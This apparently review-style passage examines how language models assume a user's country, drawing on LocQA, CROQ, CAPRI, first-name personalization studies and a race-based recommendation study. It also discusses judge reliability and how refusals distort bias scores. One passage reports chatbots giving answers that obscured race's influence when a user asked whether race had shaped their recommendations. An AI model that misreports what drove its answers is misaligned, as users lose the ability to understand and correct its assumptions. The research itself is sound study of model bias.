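A hand check covers only the languages that the checkers know. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested models in 24 languages but checked the judge by hand in only four: English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque. All four use the Latin alphabet, so the check can't show how well the judge handles Amharic or Assamese.

Accuracy also depends on the judge's instructions. When the CROQ judge had to extract specific regions as well as countries, its accuracy was 95% with the chosen instructions, but 71% and 69% with two alternatives. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues chose the instructions and measured their accuracy on the same 264 replies, so the reported figures may be slightly too high. Pawar and colleagues tried a second method, in which the judge checked whether a reply contained a known fact about a culture. This method overstated bias, because a reply listing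 dishes from around the world contains facts about many cultures without presuming any of them. Scores from the two methods correlated at only 0.22 overall, although they agreed much better for the highest-scoring countries.

Some researchers use a second judge. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their evaluation with GPT-5-mini in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two judges' scores for American bias had a correlation of 0.99, so the models ranked almost identically under both. The judges could still share an error, and the correlation would be just as high if one judge's scores were ten points higher for every model.

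Judges may have defaults of their own. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tests for this by comparing the judgments of 23 models, which were not assigned a perspective, with the labels that different demographic groups gave the same texts. Such a default matters more when the judge makes a subjective decision, such as whether a reply is offensive, than when it only has to find the name of a country.

### Refusals and forced choices

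A model may refuse to answer, ask where the user lives, or give an answer that fits none of the categories. In LocQA, the judge found neither a valid local answer nor the American one in 18.2% of replies. The rate ranged from 11.3% in English to 27.8% in Hebrew, and from 5% to 51% across models.

Replies that give no answer automatically lower the score for American bias. Suppose two models each choose the American answer in 60% of the cases where they give an answer, but the second model answers only half the questions. The American answer then appears in 60% of the first model's replies and 30% of the second's. LocQA subtracts about 26%, the share expected from overlap between countries' answers, so the first model scores 0.34 and the second 0.04.

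Mor-Lan and colleagues found that the more often a model gave an answer the judge could match, the higher its American bias, with a correlation of 0.80. When they recalculated the scores without the empty replies, the new ranking of models correlated with the old one at 0.81, so the order stayed broadly the same but some models changed places. Both scores are useful, because the one with all replies shows how often users receive an American answer, and the one without empty replies shows which country a model favours when it gives a definite answer.

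Refusals can also reverse a comparison between languages. Across the eight main models tested on CROQ, 70% of German replies referred to a German-speaking country, and 51% of Hausa replies referred to a country where Hausa is an official language. But 31% of the Hausa replies gave no usable country, compared with less than 1% of the German ones. Excluding those replies raises the Hausa figure to about 74% and leaves the German figure at 70%.

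Filling in missing answers can make scores less accurate. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) recorded unrecognisable answers to survey questions as option 3, which is the middle of a five-point scale. When asked to reply in Chinese, two Llama 2 models gave such answers 7% and 24% of the time, so the researchers had them reply in English instead. If a model's real answers averaged 4.5 and 24% of its replies were recorded as 3, its average would fall to 4.1, making it seem more moderate than it was.

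Forcing a choice avoids most refusals but changes what the test measures. The CROQ prompts instruct the model to be brief and choose the place itself. The answers show which country the model picks when it has to pick one, but not how often it would assume a country in an ordinary conversation, where it could list several or ask the user.

Multiple-choice questions have a similar effect. A breakfast question that offers only toast, rice and porridge suggests foods the model might not have mentioned and doesn't let it answer "it depends on the country". Mor-Lan and colleagues used open questions for this reason. But Pandey, Saha and Choudhury point out in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that writing an answer is harder than recognising one because there are far more possible outputs, so a poor result on an open question may reflect the difficulty of the task instead of a bias. Testing the same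 model in both formats helps to distinguish difficulty from bias, provided that the open version counts "Which country are you in?" as an answer in its own right.

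## Names and other hints about the user

Chatbots often receive a user's name before the user asks for anything. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes how ChatGPT stores a name that a user mentions, and how Pi, a chatbot from Inflection, asks every user for a first name. In an OpenAI analysis that Pawar and colleagues cite, the user's name was the most common item in ChatGPT's stored memories. A name can therefore affect an answer even when the user never meant it as a hint.

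### Advice for people with 900 different names

Pawar and colleagues tested how much a first name changes a model's advice. They took 900 first names from a dataset of Facebook users, using the 30 most popular in each of 30 countries. They put the line "My name is ...", with a request for help, in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The user then asked for advice about food and drink, clothing, or traditions and rituals. The requests included breakfast ideas and good luck charms that would suit a friend.

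Four open models (Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo, Aya Expanse and a small DeepSeek model) each wrote about 90,000 replies in English. GPT-4o-mini took a shorter version of the test. A model judge checked each reply against all 30 countries to see whether it presumed the user came from a particular culture. Under its final instructions, the judge agreed with hand labels in 91% of cases.

Some replies presume a country even when the prompt contains no name, so the researchers subtracted that rate:

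score = share of replies that presume country c, given names from country s − share that presume country c, given no name

In the main results, s and c are the same country. In an invented example, if 45% of replies to people with Korean names presumed Korea, and 3% of replies to prompts without a name did, the score would be 0.42.

Pawar and colleagues released a preprint in early 2025 and a conference version that November. The two versions describe the same test but report different results:

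| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Countries favoured without a name | Japan, India | United States, Türkiye, China, Italy |
| Average rate without a name, by model | 0.035 to 0.071 | 0.009 to 0.018 |
| Names that moved Llama most | Korean, Russian | Korean, Japanese |
| Examples of negative scores | Ireland, Brazil, Philippines | Switzerland, Canada, Sweden |
| Clothing questions, without and with names | 0.071 and 0.121 | 0.001 and 0.05 |

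A change in the judge's instructions probably explains much of this. In the preprint, the judge looked mainly at the first suggestion in a reply, so a list of festivals that began with Holi in India and continued with Japan and Brazil would have counted as presuming India. That rule would raise the rates for whichever countries a model tends to list first. In the published version, the judge had instructions to answer "no" when a reply drew on several cultures. The preprint's rates also look too high. If they are averages over all 30 countries, Mistral's 0.071 means the judge found about two presumed countries per reply on average, which is hard to reconcile with presuming a user's culture.

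The published figures are therefore the better source, and they weaken the evidence that models default to Japan and India. The default still isn't purely American, since Türkiye, China and Italy are also on the list.

The effect of adding a name is more stable across the two versions of the paper than the default is. Korean names strongly affected Llama's responses in both versions, and in the preprint the rise for Korean and Russian names was around 0.4 to 0.5. For clothing, names added about five percentage points in both versions. The preprint describes this as a 70% increase, while the published figures imply a fiftyfold one, but only because the starting rate fell almost to zero. Pawar and colleagues suggest that names strongly affect answers about clothing because clothing has such visible cultural markers. Without a name, questions containing the word "tradition" produced very few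 presumptions, but with one they produced a disproportionate share.

Some numbers are identical in both versions, including those for tradition questions (0.061 without names and 0.098 with them) and for individual names. These numbers may come from the older judge, so they are best read as rough comparisons.

### What a negative score means

A negative score for Brazil means that the model's replies presumed Brazil less often with a Brazilian name than with no name. It doesn't mean that a Brazilian name makes the model avoid Brazil. If 4% of replies presumed Brazil without a name and 3% did with a Brazilian name, the score would be −0.01.

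Pawar and colleagues interpret negative scores to mean that a model has not learned a strong link between the names and the country, so its suggestions become more varied. Names can also suggest a different country. Ashley is on the lists for both the United States and Canada, but 10.71% of replies to Ashley were written as if the user were from the United States, and 0.40% as if the user were from Canada. If most popular Canadian names work like this, they will make advice less likely to fit Canada.

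Adding any name to a prompt may change the replies. In the preprint, names from other countries lowered the rates for Japan, China and India, the countries that dominated the replies without names. A score for Brazil could therefore fall just because the prompt contains a name. Comparing Brazilian names with names from the other 29 countries, instead of with no name, would separate the effect of a Brazilian name from the effect of having any name.

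Negative scores are also necessarily small, because a score can't fall by more than the rate it started from. A country presumed in 2% of replies without a name can score no lower than −0.02. Positive scores can be much larger, as the Korean result shows. A slightly negative score is weak evidence unless its size clearly exceeds the variation between repeated runs.

### Names that several countries share

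Names from the same country can differ widely in their effect, which the country's average doesn't show. Each of the 900 names had about 400 replies across the four models, for a total of 360,000. In the preprint, 133 of the replies to Daisuke presumed Japan and 115 of those to Pooja presumed India. Nicole had the strongest effect of any Canadian name, with eight replies that presumed Canada.

Replies presumed a culture less often for names on more than one country's list (about 4%) than for other names (7%). When replies did presume a culture for a shared name, they often favoured one or two large countries. For Juan, the rates were 13.90% for Mexico, 11.32% for the United States, 6.21% for Spain and 2.95% for Peru. Pawar and colleagues call this flattening, because suggestions for a name with several possible backgrounds come mostly from the dominant one.

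They also asked the models directly where each name came from, first allowing a list of countries and then asking for a single guess. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, the models included Canada in the list but chose another country as the single guess. The figure was 55% for Brazil and the United Kingdom, and 20% for Italy. Choosing another country can be reasonable. The United States has a far larger population than Canada, so it is the better guess for someone called Mark if nothing else is known. But a model that acts on that guess will give American advice to every Canadian called Mark.

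The models' guesses did not always match their advice. For 72.5% of the shared names, the guessed country was also the one that the suggestions favoured most. For 23.1%, the two had no connection. A model might label a name American or French, then give advice with nothing recognisably from that country. The judge may explain some of these cases, since a sandwich is harder to identify as American than kimchi is as Korean. Others look like real inconsistencies. The models often assigned Mexican and Peruvian names to Spain when forced to choose, yet their advice to Juan was Mexican about twice as often as Spanish.

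### Recognising a country without acting on it

Miao and colleagues studied this mismatch with CAPRI, a set of 4,992 conversations. Each conversation is about one of 172 images, and the user is from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom or the United States. In one, the user asks whether a shop can deliver a chair to postal code 44200, gives her name as Marion Lefebvre, and then asks for the price. The model has to estimate the price from the picture, but it is scored only on whether it uses the correct currency, the euro.

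There are 3,672 conversations about temperature, distance, speed, room size and price, where each country has a correct unit. The other 1,320 concern words such as "evening" and "few", which have no single correct meaning. Every conversation exists at six cue levels, from the bare question to a statement such as "I am from France". At each level, the researchers asked a model where the user came from and, separately, had it answer the user's question.

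With no cues, the models almost never named the right country, but they used the right unit about 30% to 60% of the time. With one cue, they named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two, almost always. Their use of the right unit rose much more slowly, and even with both cues, it lagged behind their recognition of the country. When users stated their country, the gap narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2, which still often used the wrong units.

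The models failed even though the prompt told them to fit the answer to the user's preferences and cultural background. Ordinary users rarely give such an instruction, so the gap could be wider in everyday use. But the test was also stricter than everyday use because it required one number and one unit. A chatbot could normally say "25 °C (77 °F)", which suits users of either unit.

The formula splits a model's answer into the weight on each country and the answer given that country. If the models' outputs followed this formula, a model that could identify a French user almost every time would also answer in Celsius almost every time. The models could identify the user's country but often failed to answer in Celsius, so they were not reliably using the country to choose their answers.

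Models chose the right units more often when they reasoned in writing before answering, a technique called chain of thought. Telling them to infer the user's background first improved their choices further. The best models then used the right unit at least as often as they recognized the country. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models still had a clear gap between the two.

The written reasoning probably helps by making an implicit cue explicit. Once the model has written that the user is French, it continues from text that includes that statement. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap did not close completely even when users stated their country. The reasoning may also help by connecting the country to the units used there. Miao and colleagues found that models given the instruction often wrote out that connection.

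CAPRI's design limits how far these findings extend. To save money, the researchers tested only one closed commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so larger commercial models may do better. In some conversations, one of the cues is a unit, such as the user's remark that it feels like 25 °C, so a model could answer in metres by staying with the metric system, without inferring a country. CAPRI also mixes names with phone numbers, postal codes, newspapers and date formats, so its overall scores don't show the effect of a name alone.

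### Defaults in CAPRI

The bare questions in CAPRI also show what models assume when they have no information about the user. Most models named no country when asked where the user came from. When models did name a country, it was most often the United States. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen declined to guess, while the 32-billion-parameter version named the United States 94% of the time.

Yet when the models answered the questions, they mostly used metric units, not American ones. They gave prices in dollars, and Gemini did so every time. A model can therefore guess that the user is American and still give the temperature in Celsius, so the country it names doesn't reliably predict its other defaults.

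The frequency of words in training text only partly explains the models' defaults. Miao and colleagues counted terms in large collections of web text and found 113 million instances of "USD", about twice as many as for all the other currencies in the test combined. That fits the models' preference for dollars. But the models preferred metric units for speed, even though imperial units made up about 70% of the mentions of speed.

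A model that defaults to metric units could also score 70% on units with very little adaptation. By CAPRI's answer key, a program that always answered in metric units and dollars would be right in about 74% of conversations without reading any of them. Without cues, the models scored lower than that, at 30% to 60%, so their preference for metric units can't have been uniform.

Words such as "evening" and "few" gave less clear results. Miao and colleagues report that models' defaults sometimes resemble those of their developer's country. Part of their evidence is that "I am from China" changed two of 132 answers (1.5%) from Qwen, a Chinese model, while "I am from the United States" changed five (3.8%). "I am from Israel" also changed two. The researchers warn that the figures for single countries are trends, not firm rankings. A difference of three answers is too small to support a link with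 the developer's country.

### Should a model adapt to a name?

Two studies score similar behaviour in opposite ways. The name study by Pawar and colleagues works like an invariance test, so it counts it as bias if a model suggests Korean breakfasts to people with Korean names. CAPRI, by Miao and colleagues, is an adaptation test, so a model that uses Celsius for people with French names and French phone numbers is scored as correct.

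Part of the difference comes from the questions. A French user benefits from Celsius regardless of taste, while breakfast is a matter of preference. But the name study also includes questions whose answers depend on the country. For example, it asks what food to expect at a wedding, which depends on where the wedding is. It also asks what to eat for more energy, where there is little reason for the country to matter. A single score for both kinds of question mixes helpful adaptation with unwanted assumptions. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that some adaptation may match what users expect, and that deciding which kind is harmful is a value judgement.

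Eloundou and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether a model should adapt its answers to a user's name. Adapting could produce the most useful answers on average, but a name is not a reliable guide to a person's background. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of people with a certain name would welcome suggestions from the country associated with it, and 20% would not. Suppose also that a good guess gains a user 1 point and a bad guess loses them 3. Adapting then gains 0.8 points and loses 0.6 per user, so it helps on average even though it gives 20% of these users worse answers.

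The average doesn't show which users are worse off. A woman called Ji-woo who grew up in Chicago with Korean parents gets the wrong guess every time she asks what to wear to a wedding, while most people called Ji-woo never do. Pawar and colleagues compare this repeated experience to a persistent microaggression for people from migrant or multicultural families. Supporters of adaptation have to argue that wrong guesses are rare or do little harm, or that a gain for most users justifies repeated harm to the same few. Opponents have to accept that a generic answer also suits some people better than others.

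In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, a study of race in the United States, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that generic answers are not equally good for everyone. They asked seven chatbots of that time to recommend universities or neighbourhoods, using about 120,000 synthetic requests. Some requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others hinted at it through dialect or through things associated with a group, such as an organisation or a sport. The rest gave no indication of race. They then used government statistics to calculate the average share of people of the user's race in the recommended places.

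Stating a race generally shifted the recommendations towards places with more people of that race. Things associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, while dialect had a minimal effect that was only sometimes statistically significant. However, recommendations for White users stayed close to those for users who revealed nothing. Leaving out all signs of identity therefore removed the stereotypes but left a default that suited White users best. Other users had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that matched them equally well.

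Even stated identities led to narrow advice, which complicates the rule that a model should ignore hints and adapt only when a user states an identity. When users said they were Black, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended contained only 7.8% of the Black residents of the cities in the test, while those that Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained more than half. Hints also led to stereotypes. When only the dialect differed, models described neighbourhoods as "chef-friendly" to Hispanic users and "foodie-friendly" to Asian users.

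The effect of cues associated with race is harder to interpret. Kantharuban and colleagues collected these cues by asking each model what it associated with each race, then edited the lists by hand. Because the models already linked these cues to race, cues from real conversations might have weaker effects. A user who mentions volunteering for an organisation also reveals an interest, which could reasonably affect a recommendation whatever the user's race.

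OpenAI's own study suggests that names seldom lead to harmful stereotypes in ChatGPT. Eloundou and colleagues took the first messages of real conversations, had OpenAI's models answer them under different user names, and used another model to compare the replies. The work covered six models and millions of conversations. With random English prompts, fewer than 0.1% of reply pairs contained a harmful gender stereotype. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2%. The other models averaged below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in reply quality by gender or race.

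Reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for preferred answers, seems to have reduced the bias. Across four models, the bias was 3 to 12 times smaller afterward.

These low rates are compatible with the much larger effects in the name study. Eloundou and colleagues looked for harmful stereotypes, and a reply can presume a culture without being harmful. A name is also unlikely to affect the answer to many everyday requests, such as fixing a piece of code. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, but the researchers single out restaurant recommendations as an exception, because a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. This task is very similar to the advice questions that Pawar and colleagues asked. The judging model agreed less well with human raters on race than on gender, so the racial figures are less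 certain.

Instead of silently adapting to the name or ignoring it, a model can respond with a question, suggestions from several places, or a statement of what it has assumed. Pawar et al. and Kantharuban et al. both want models to disclose such assumptions, which would let Ji-woo correct a wrong guess. But in the race study, when a user asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the chatbots' answers obscured its effect.

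The reliability of the cue matters as well. A delivery address or local phone number is good evidence of where someone lives, so using it to choose a currency carries little risk. A first name is weaker evidence because it mostly reflects the parents' choice. Someone called Antoine who lives in Boston needs prices in dollars, and a model should give more weight to his postal code than to his name.

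### What else a name carries

Even when a name clearly affects a model's answers, the cause may not be culture. Eloundou and colleagues note that language models associate names with gender, race, religion and age to varying extents. Names can also suggest class, as Kevin does in Germany. If a model recommends beer to Kevin and wine to Philippe, the difference could come from nationality or class.

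Age can have a similar effect. Some names were most popular decades ago, so a model may associate them with older people. If it recommends more formal clothes to Linda than to Ashley, nationality can't be the reason, because both names are on the American list. But if Linda gets more formal recommendations than a user with a young-sounding Brazilian name, a researcher could easily mistake an effect of age for one of country.

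Religion and country are harder to separate. Mohammed is on the lists for Morocco and Egypt, and a model might leave pork and alcohol out of its suggestions for a user with that name. It could do the same for a Muslim user in France or Indonesia, in which case it would be responding to religion. A judge that looks only for signs of a country might also miss this change, because a menu without pork doesn't point to any single country.

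Gender can affect advice, especially about clothing. Pawar and colleagues controlled for it by using equal numbers of male and female names from each country. Gender can also affect how a model interprets an ambiguous question. In one example from OpenAI's study, a user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects varied with the user's name. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some", so a name's effect can depend on wording unrelated to gender or culture.

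How often a name occurs in the training text matters too. A common name is more likely to be a single token, while a model may split a rare one into pieces that also occur in unrelated words. A rare name also occurs in fewer contexts. If these are mainly articles about one country, the model may connect the name with that country more firmly than it would a name that appears in many contexts. Pawar and colleagues used popular names partly to avoid problems with splitting, but a name that is popular in South Africa may still be rare in a model's training text.

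Uneven representation of names makes it harder to compare countries. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that countries with high internet use, such as Japan and South Korea, are better represented in both their list of names and the models' training data. Korean names may have large effects because they are distinctive and fairly common in the training data. A smaller effect for another country's names could mean only that those names appear there less often, not that the model treats those users more fairly.

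Researchers can measure some of these influences with placebo names, such as another German name that differs from Kevin in its class association. They can use birth records to help match names by age, and counts from large text collections, like those Miao and colleagues made for currencies, to help match them by frequency.

It also helps to repeat the test with a different kind of cue. Kantharuban and colleagues found different effects for dialect, mentions of things associated with a race, and stated race, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) makes the same point in its title. If Korean names change a model's advice but a Korean postal code doesn't, the model may be responding more to the names' associations than to where the user lives.

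## Questions that do not say which country is meant

If a prompt contains no name, shop or phone number, its language is the only clue to where the user lives. Mor-Lan and colleagues built LocQA from 44 questions of this kind, about things like the shape of a stop sign, the number of seats in the parliament and fines for jaywalking. Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers of each language. This produced 2,156 answers, 44 for each of 49 locales. Spanish has the most locales, with 20, while Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each.

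The translators had to word every question so that it did not indicate a country. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for a parliament because "Knesset" refers to Israel's. Some questions do not apply to every country. If a country has no prime minister, for example, the correct answer to the question about a prime minister's terms is "Not applicable".

In the main test, each model received only the question, with no restrictions on its answer. The 32 models ranged from open ones with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

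### Counting American answers

LocQA's score for American bias subtracts the replies in which the American answer would match a local one by coincidence:

US bias = share of replies that include the US answer − share expected by coincidence

The second term is the share expected from a model that picks one of the language's countries at random and gives only that country's answer. For German, LocQA includes Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so a question adds 1/3 to the expected total if the US answer is correct in one of them and nothing if it is correct in none. Dividing the total by 44, the number of German replies, gives the expected share. If that share were 0.25 and the US answer appeared in 20 replies (0.45), the score would be 0.20. Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated a score for each of the 11 languages other than English and averaged the scores so that Spanish, with its 20 countries,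 would not dominate.

On average, 50% of replies included the US answer, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence, so the mean score was 0.24. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

The score doesn't show whether the local answer was there as well, so Mor-Lan and colleagues also sorted the American answers by kind:

| Kind | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the US answer accompanies the local one | 17.5% | A Korean question about the phone code gets +82, but also +1 and +81 |
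| Selection: countries differ, and the model picks the answer that the US shares | 8.7% | A Spanish question about the emergency number gets 911 |
| Erasure: the US answer replaces the local one | 6.5% | A French question about when the constitution was signed gets 17 September 1787 |
| Framing: the reply uses the US or English as a point of comparison | 1.4% | A Spanish question about verb forms gets the Spanish answer and a comparison with English |

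These come to about 34% of replies. The other 16% that included the US answer mostly did so by coincidence. For example, the drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the US. Erasure is the worst of the four for users, because someone who asks about the French constitution learns nothing about it, but it is much less common than the average score of 0.24 might suggest.

The default was strongest for questions about the state, such as the currency or the type of electric plug, with a score of 0.30. It was weakest for law, at 0.05. Part of this gap arises because two of the three legal questions have yes-or-no answers. Coincidence therefore accounts for 54% of the replies, and the score for law cannot exceed 0.46. Dividing each score by its maximum gives 0.34 for the state and 0.11 for law, which reduces the difference from sixfold to threefold. The threefold figure is a rough estimate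 because there were only three legal questions.

### When a longer list looks like a bias

Suppose a model answers all 44 Korean questions with only Korean facts. Its developer then trains it to be more informative, and in 10 replies where the American answer is different, it adds the answers for the United States, Japan and Britain after the Korean one. The share of replies that include the US answer, and therefore the score, rises by 10/44, or 0.23. This is almost as large as the average bias in LocQA, yet the model still puts Korea first and doesn't prefer the United States to Japan or Britain.

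In Spanish, even a complete answer counts towards the US bias score. The United States is one of LocQA's 20 Spanish-speaking locales, so a reply that correctly lists every locale's emergency number must include 911. A model that gave complete lists for every question would get the highest possible US bias score in Spanish.

The same problem affects the 0.95 correlation between longer lists and US bias after instruction tuning. If the number of answers includes American ones, each of the 10 longer Korean replies adds to both measures, whatever the model's preferences. The correlation therefore can't show that tuned models favour the United States over other foreign countries.

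To show that, Mor-Lan and colleagues would have needed to count other foreign answers too. Their judge checked only for the American answer and the answers of countries where the language is spoken, so it did not count the Japanese code in the Korean reply. Scoring the same replies for a "Japan bias" or a "UK bias" would be a useful placebo test. If the Japanese answer appeared in Korean replies as often as the American one, the explanation would be that the replies list many countries' answers, rather than that the model has an American default.

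*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* avoided this problem by having a bilingual annotator label each reply with the country whose rules it mainly used, and put replies that compared several countries in a separate category. The prompts were 60 short phrases, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. The seven models included GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, which are newer than any in LocQA. A second annotator labelled a sample of 150 replies and agreed with the first on 83% of them.

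With this rule, the American default in Chinese almost disappeared. Without a system prompt, about 1% of the models' replies to Chinese prompts relied on American rules. Chinese rules appeared in 43% of the replies from the four American-made models and 62% of those from the three Chinese-made ones. Replies that named several countries made up 8% and 19%, respectively. Some of these may have mentioned the United States, in which case LocQA would have counted them as American.

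The same models did show an American default in English. Without a system prompt, American-made models relied on American rules in 29% of replies and Chinese-made models in 16%. Most of the other replies compared countries or stayed general. Across all three system prompts in the study, GPT-5.4 used American rules least often of the American-made models, in 25% of its English replies, compared with 54% for Gemini 3 Flash.

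A stricter rule might change the results less for Hebrew or Indonesian than for Chinese, which has a great deal of text about a single large country. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the American bias outside English consists of extra examples. This objection least affects LocQA's finding of erasure, which occurred in 6.5% of replies.

### Countries that share a language

A Spanish speaker in Honduras can also get the wrong answer because the model assumes Mexico. LocQA measures this with a second score for each country:

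regional score = country's share of matching answers ÷ share expected by chance

Suppose 30 of a model's replies in Portuguese match the answer for Brazil and 15 match the answer for Portugal. Brazil then has two thirds of the matches and Portugal one third. Dividing each share by the half expected by chance gives scores of 1.33 and 0.67. A score above 1 means the model favours that country. For languages spoken in more countries, the chance share also accounts for answers that countries have in common, because a country whose rules resemble its neighbours' will match more replies by accident.

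In Spanish, models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, they favoured the United States, while South Africa, New Zealand and Australia scored low.

Countries with more speakers generally had higher scores. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between a country's score and the logarithm of its number of speakers, and a country with ten times as many speakers scored about 0.19 higher. The logarithm explained 41% of the variation in scores, compared with 14% for a linear fit to the number of speakers. They call the models "demographic probability engines", but this overstates the link, since more than half of the variation has other causes. The amount of text about each country is a likely cause, though they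 didn't test it.

The regional score treats equal representation as the ideal, which is not always best for users. A model that favoured Mexico and Honduras equally would score better but help fewer people than one that always assumed Mexico, the larger country. However, always assuming the larger country fails everyone from the smaller one, as it does with names that several countries share. Listing answers for several countries avoids the choice, but it raises the US bias score whenever the United States is on the list.

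### What remains when the prompt names the country

Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the test with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?", to check whether American answers persisted. They calculated what share of the remaining wrong replies contained the US answer. This share tended to be higher in more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those with an accuracy above 70%. They conclude that the American default does not simply disappear as models improve.

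Wrong American answers can make up a larger share of a model's mistakes even when there are fewer of them. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and 10% of its mistakes are American answers, while a better one is right 90% of the time and 30% of its mistakes are American answers. Wrong American answers then make up 4% of the first model's replies and 3% of the second's.

This measure also counts US answers generously, because the judge's instructions included those that a reply mentioned only for comparison. Still, it is useful for developers to know that American answers remain a common type of mistake in good models, because they could look for this mistake specifically instead of waiting for accuracy to improve.

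### Telling the model to choose a place

Models often avoid committing to one country, but telling them to give only one answer can change this. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* tested this instruction as a system prompt. American rules then appeared in 74.5% of English replies, up from about 24% with no system prompt. In Chinese, the share of replies with Chinese rules rose only from 51% to 53%. The models' more cautious replies had therefore mostly hidden an American preference in English.

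Every prompt in CROQ, a set of cultural questions from Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, requires the model to choose a place. A typical one reads "What values shape family life in region/place? Be brief. Choose yourself the place." The set has 1,320 questions, 20 on each of 66 subjects, from folklore to trade. The researchers generated them with the help of GPT-5.1, checked them by hand and translated them into 24 languages. They gave all 31,680 versions to eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and used a model judge to extract up to five places from each reply.

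The models mostly named a country where the prompt's language is official. Such countries made up between 43% (Command R) and 78% (GPT-4o-mini) of each model's results. By language, the share was lowest for English, at 31%, even though English is official in many countries, and highest for Assamese, an official language in India, at 83%. The models also named a wider range of countries when prompted in languages with more text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and the number of countries named was 0.84.

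Among the other countries, Japan had the most references (13,261), followed by the United States (9,518), India, China and France. Japan appeared more often than the United States in the output of five models, less often in the output of two, and equally often in Gemini's.

These totals exaggerate Japan's lead because they leave out references to countries where the prompt's language is official. In replies to English prompts, the 2,893 references to Japan count, but references to the United States don't. Leaving out both English and Japanese prompts gives a fairer comparison, with 10,368 references to Japan and 8,782 to the United States. Japan leads in 11 of the remaining 22 languages, including Chinese, Russian and French, and the United States leads in the other 11, including Korean, Swahili and Hausa.

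The models still named Japan more often than the United States (2,893 times versus 2,028) when prompted in English, even though English gives them a reason to choose the United States. If they had an American default, they would have named the United States more often.

One reason for the difference from LocQA is the instruction to choose a place. A user who asks for the emergency number wants the local one, so the answer shows which country the model assumes the user is in. But a request to pick any place and describe its dances is a request for an example, and Japan can be a good example for a user anywhere. CROQ therefore measures which countries a model chooses as examples. This overlaps with, but differs from, its assumptions about where the user lives.

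What the questions are about also matters. LocQA asks mostly about laws, institutions and official standards, while CROQ also covers crafts, rituals and etiquette, for which Japan may be a more familiar example than the United States. CROQ's results fit this explanation. The United States overtook Japan on questions about geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on questions about politics and history.

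The two tests also count answers differently. LocQA counts the American answer even when it appears beside a correct local one, while a brief CROQ reply usually describes a single place. Asking CROQ's questions without the last instruction would help separate the effects of forcing a choice and of the subject.

### When in training the defaults appear

To find out where these preferences come from, researchers can compare the same model at different stages of training. Instruction tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to sample requests. Later stages reward responses that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

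CROQ compared eight base models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families with their instruction-tuned versions, using only the English questions. On average, references to Japan rose from 148 to 341 after tuning, with an increase in every model. References to Russia fell from 26 to 3, and those to Mexico from 34 to 14. The tuned models named more countries in total, but in seven of the eight, a few countries made up a larger share of the references.

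The figures show a sharp increase only for Japan, although Fernandez de Landa and colleagues describe one for the United States as well. References to the United States rose on average from 299 in the base models to 343 in the tuned models, with increases in four models and decreases in the other four. The base models also failed to name a usable country for 243 questions on average, compared with 13 for the tuned models. As a share of usable replies, American references fell slightly, from 28% to 26%, while Japanese ones rose from 14% to 26%.

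The base models already had an American default, naming the United States about twice as often as Japan or India, the next most frequent countries. After tuning, the models named Japan as often as the United States.

For a closer look, the researchers used OLMo, a family of open models whose developer releases versions from several stages of training. The table gives the number of references in reply to the 1,320 English questions:

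| Model | Country | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |
| | United States | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Japan | 61 | 361 | 221 |
| | United States | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Japan | 35 | 395 | 478 |
| | United States | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | Japan | 35 | 453 | 386 |
| | United States | 186 | 213 | 289 |

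Most of the change in the counts came with supervised fine-tuning rather than the later stages, as Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude. But fine-tuning moved the smaller OLMo 2 model mainly towards the United States, while it moved both versions of OLMo 3, which started from the same base model, towards Japan. This suggests that the sample responses used in fine-tuning matter more than fine-tuning itself. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 is public, so researchers could check how often its responses use Japan as an example.

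A base model may not treat a question as something to answer, which weakens the comparison. The researchers therefore gave the base models four worked examples, two of which named a country, and discarded replies that only repeated one of those countries. Even so, the OLMo 3 base model gave no usable country for 608 of the 1,320 questions. The examples could also have made its choices more varied, so the researchers checked by giving the same examples to the final versions of three OLMo models. The results varied somewhat with the prompt, especially in the smaller models, but Japan, the United States and India remained prominent. The examples therefore probably don't explain the main result.

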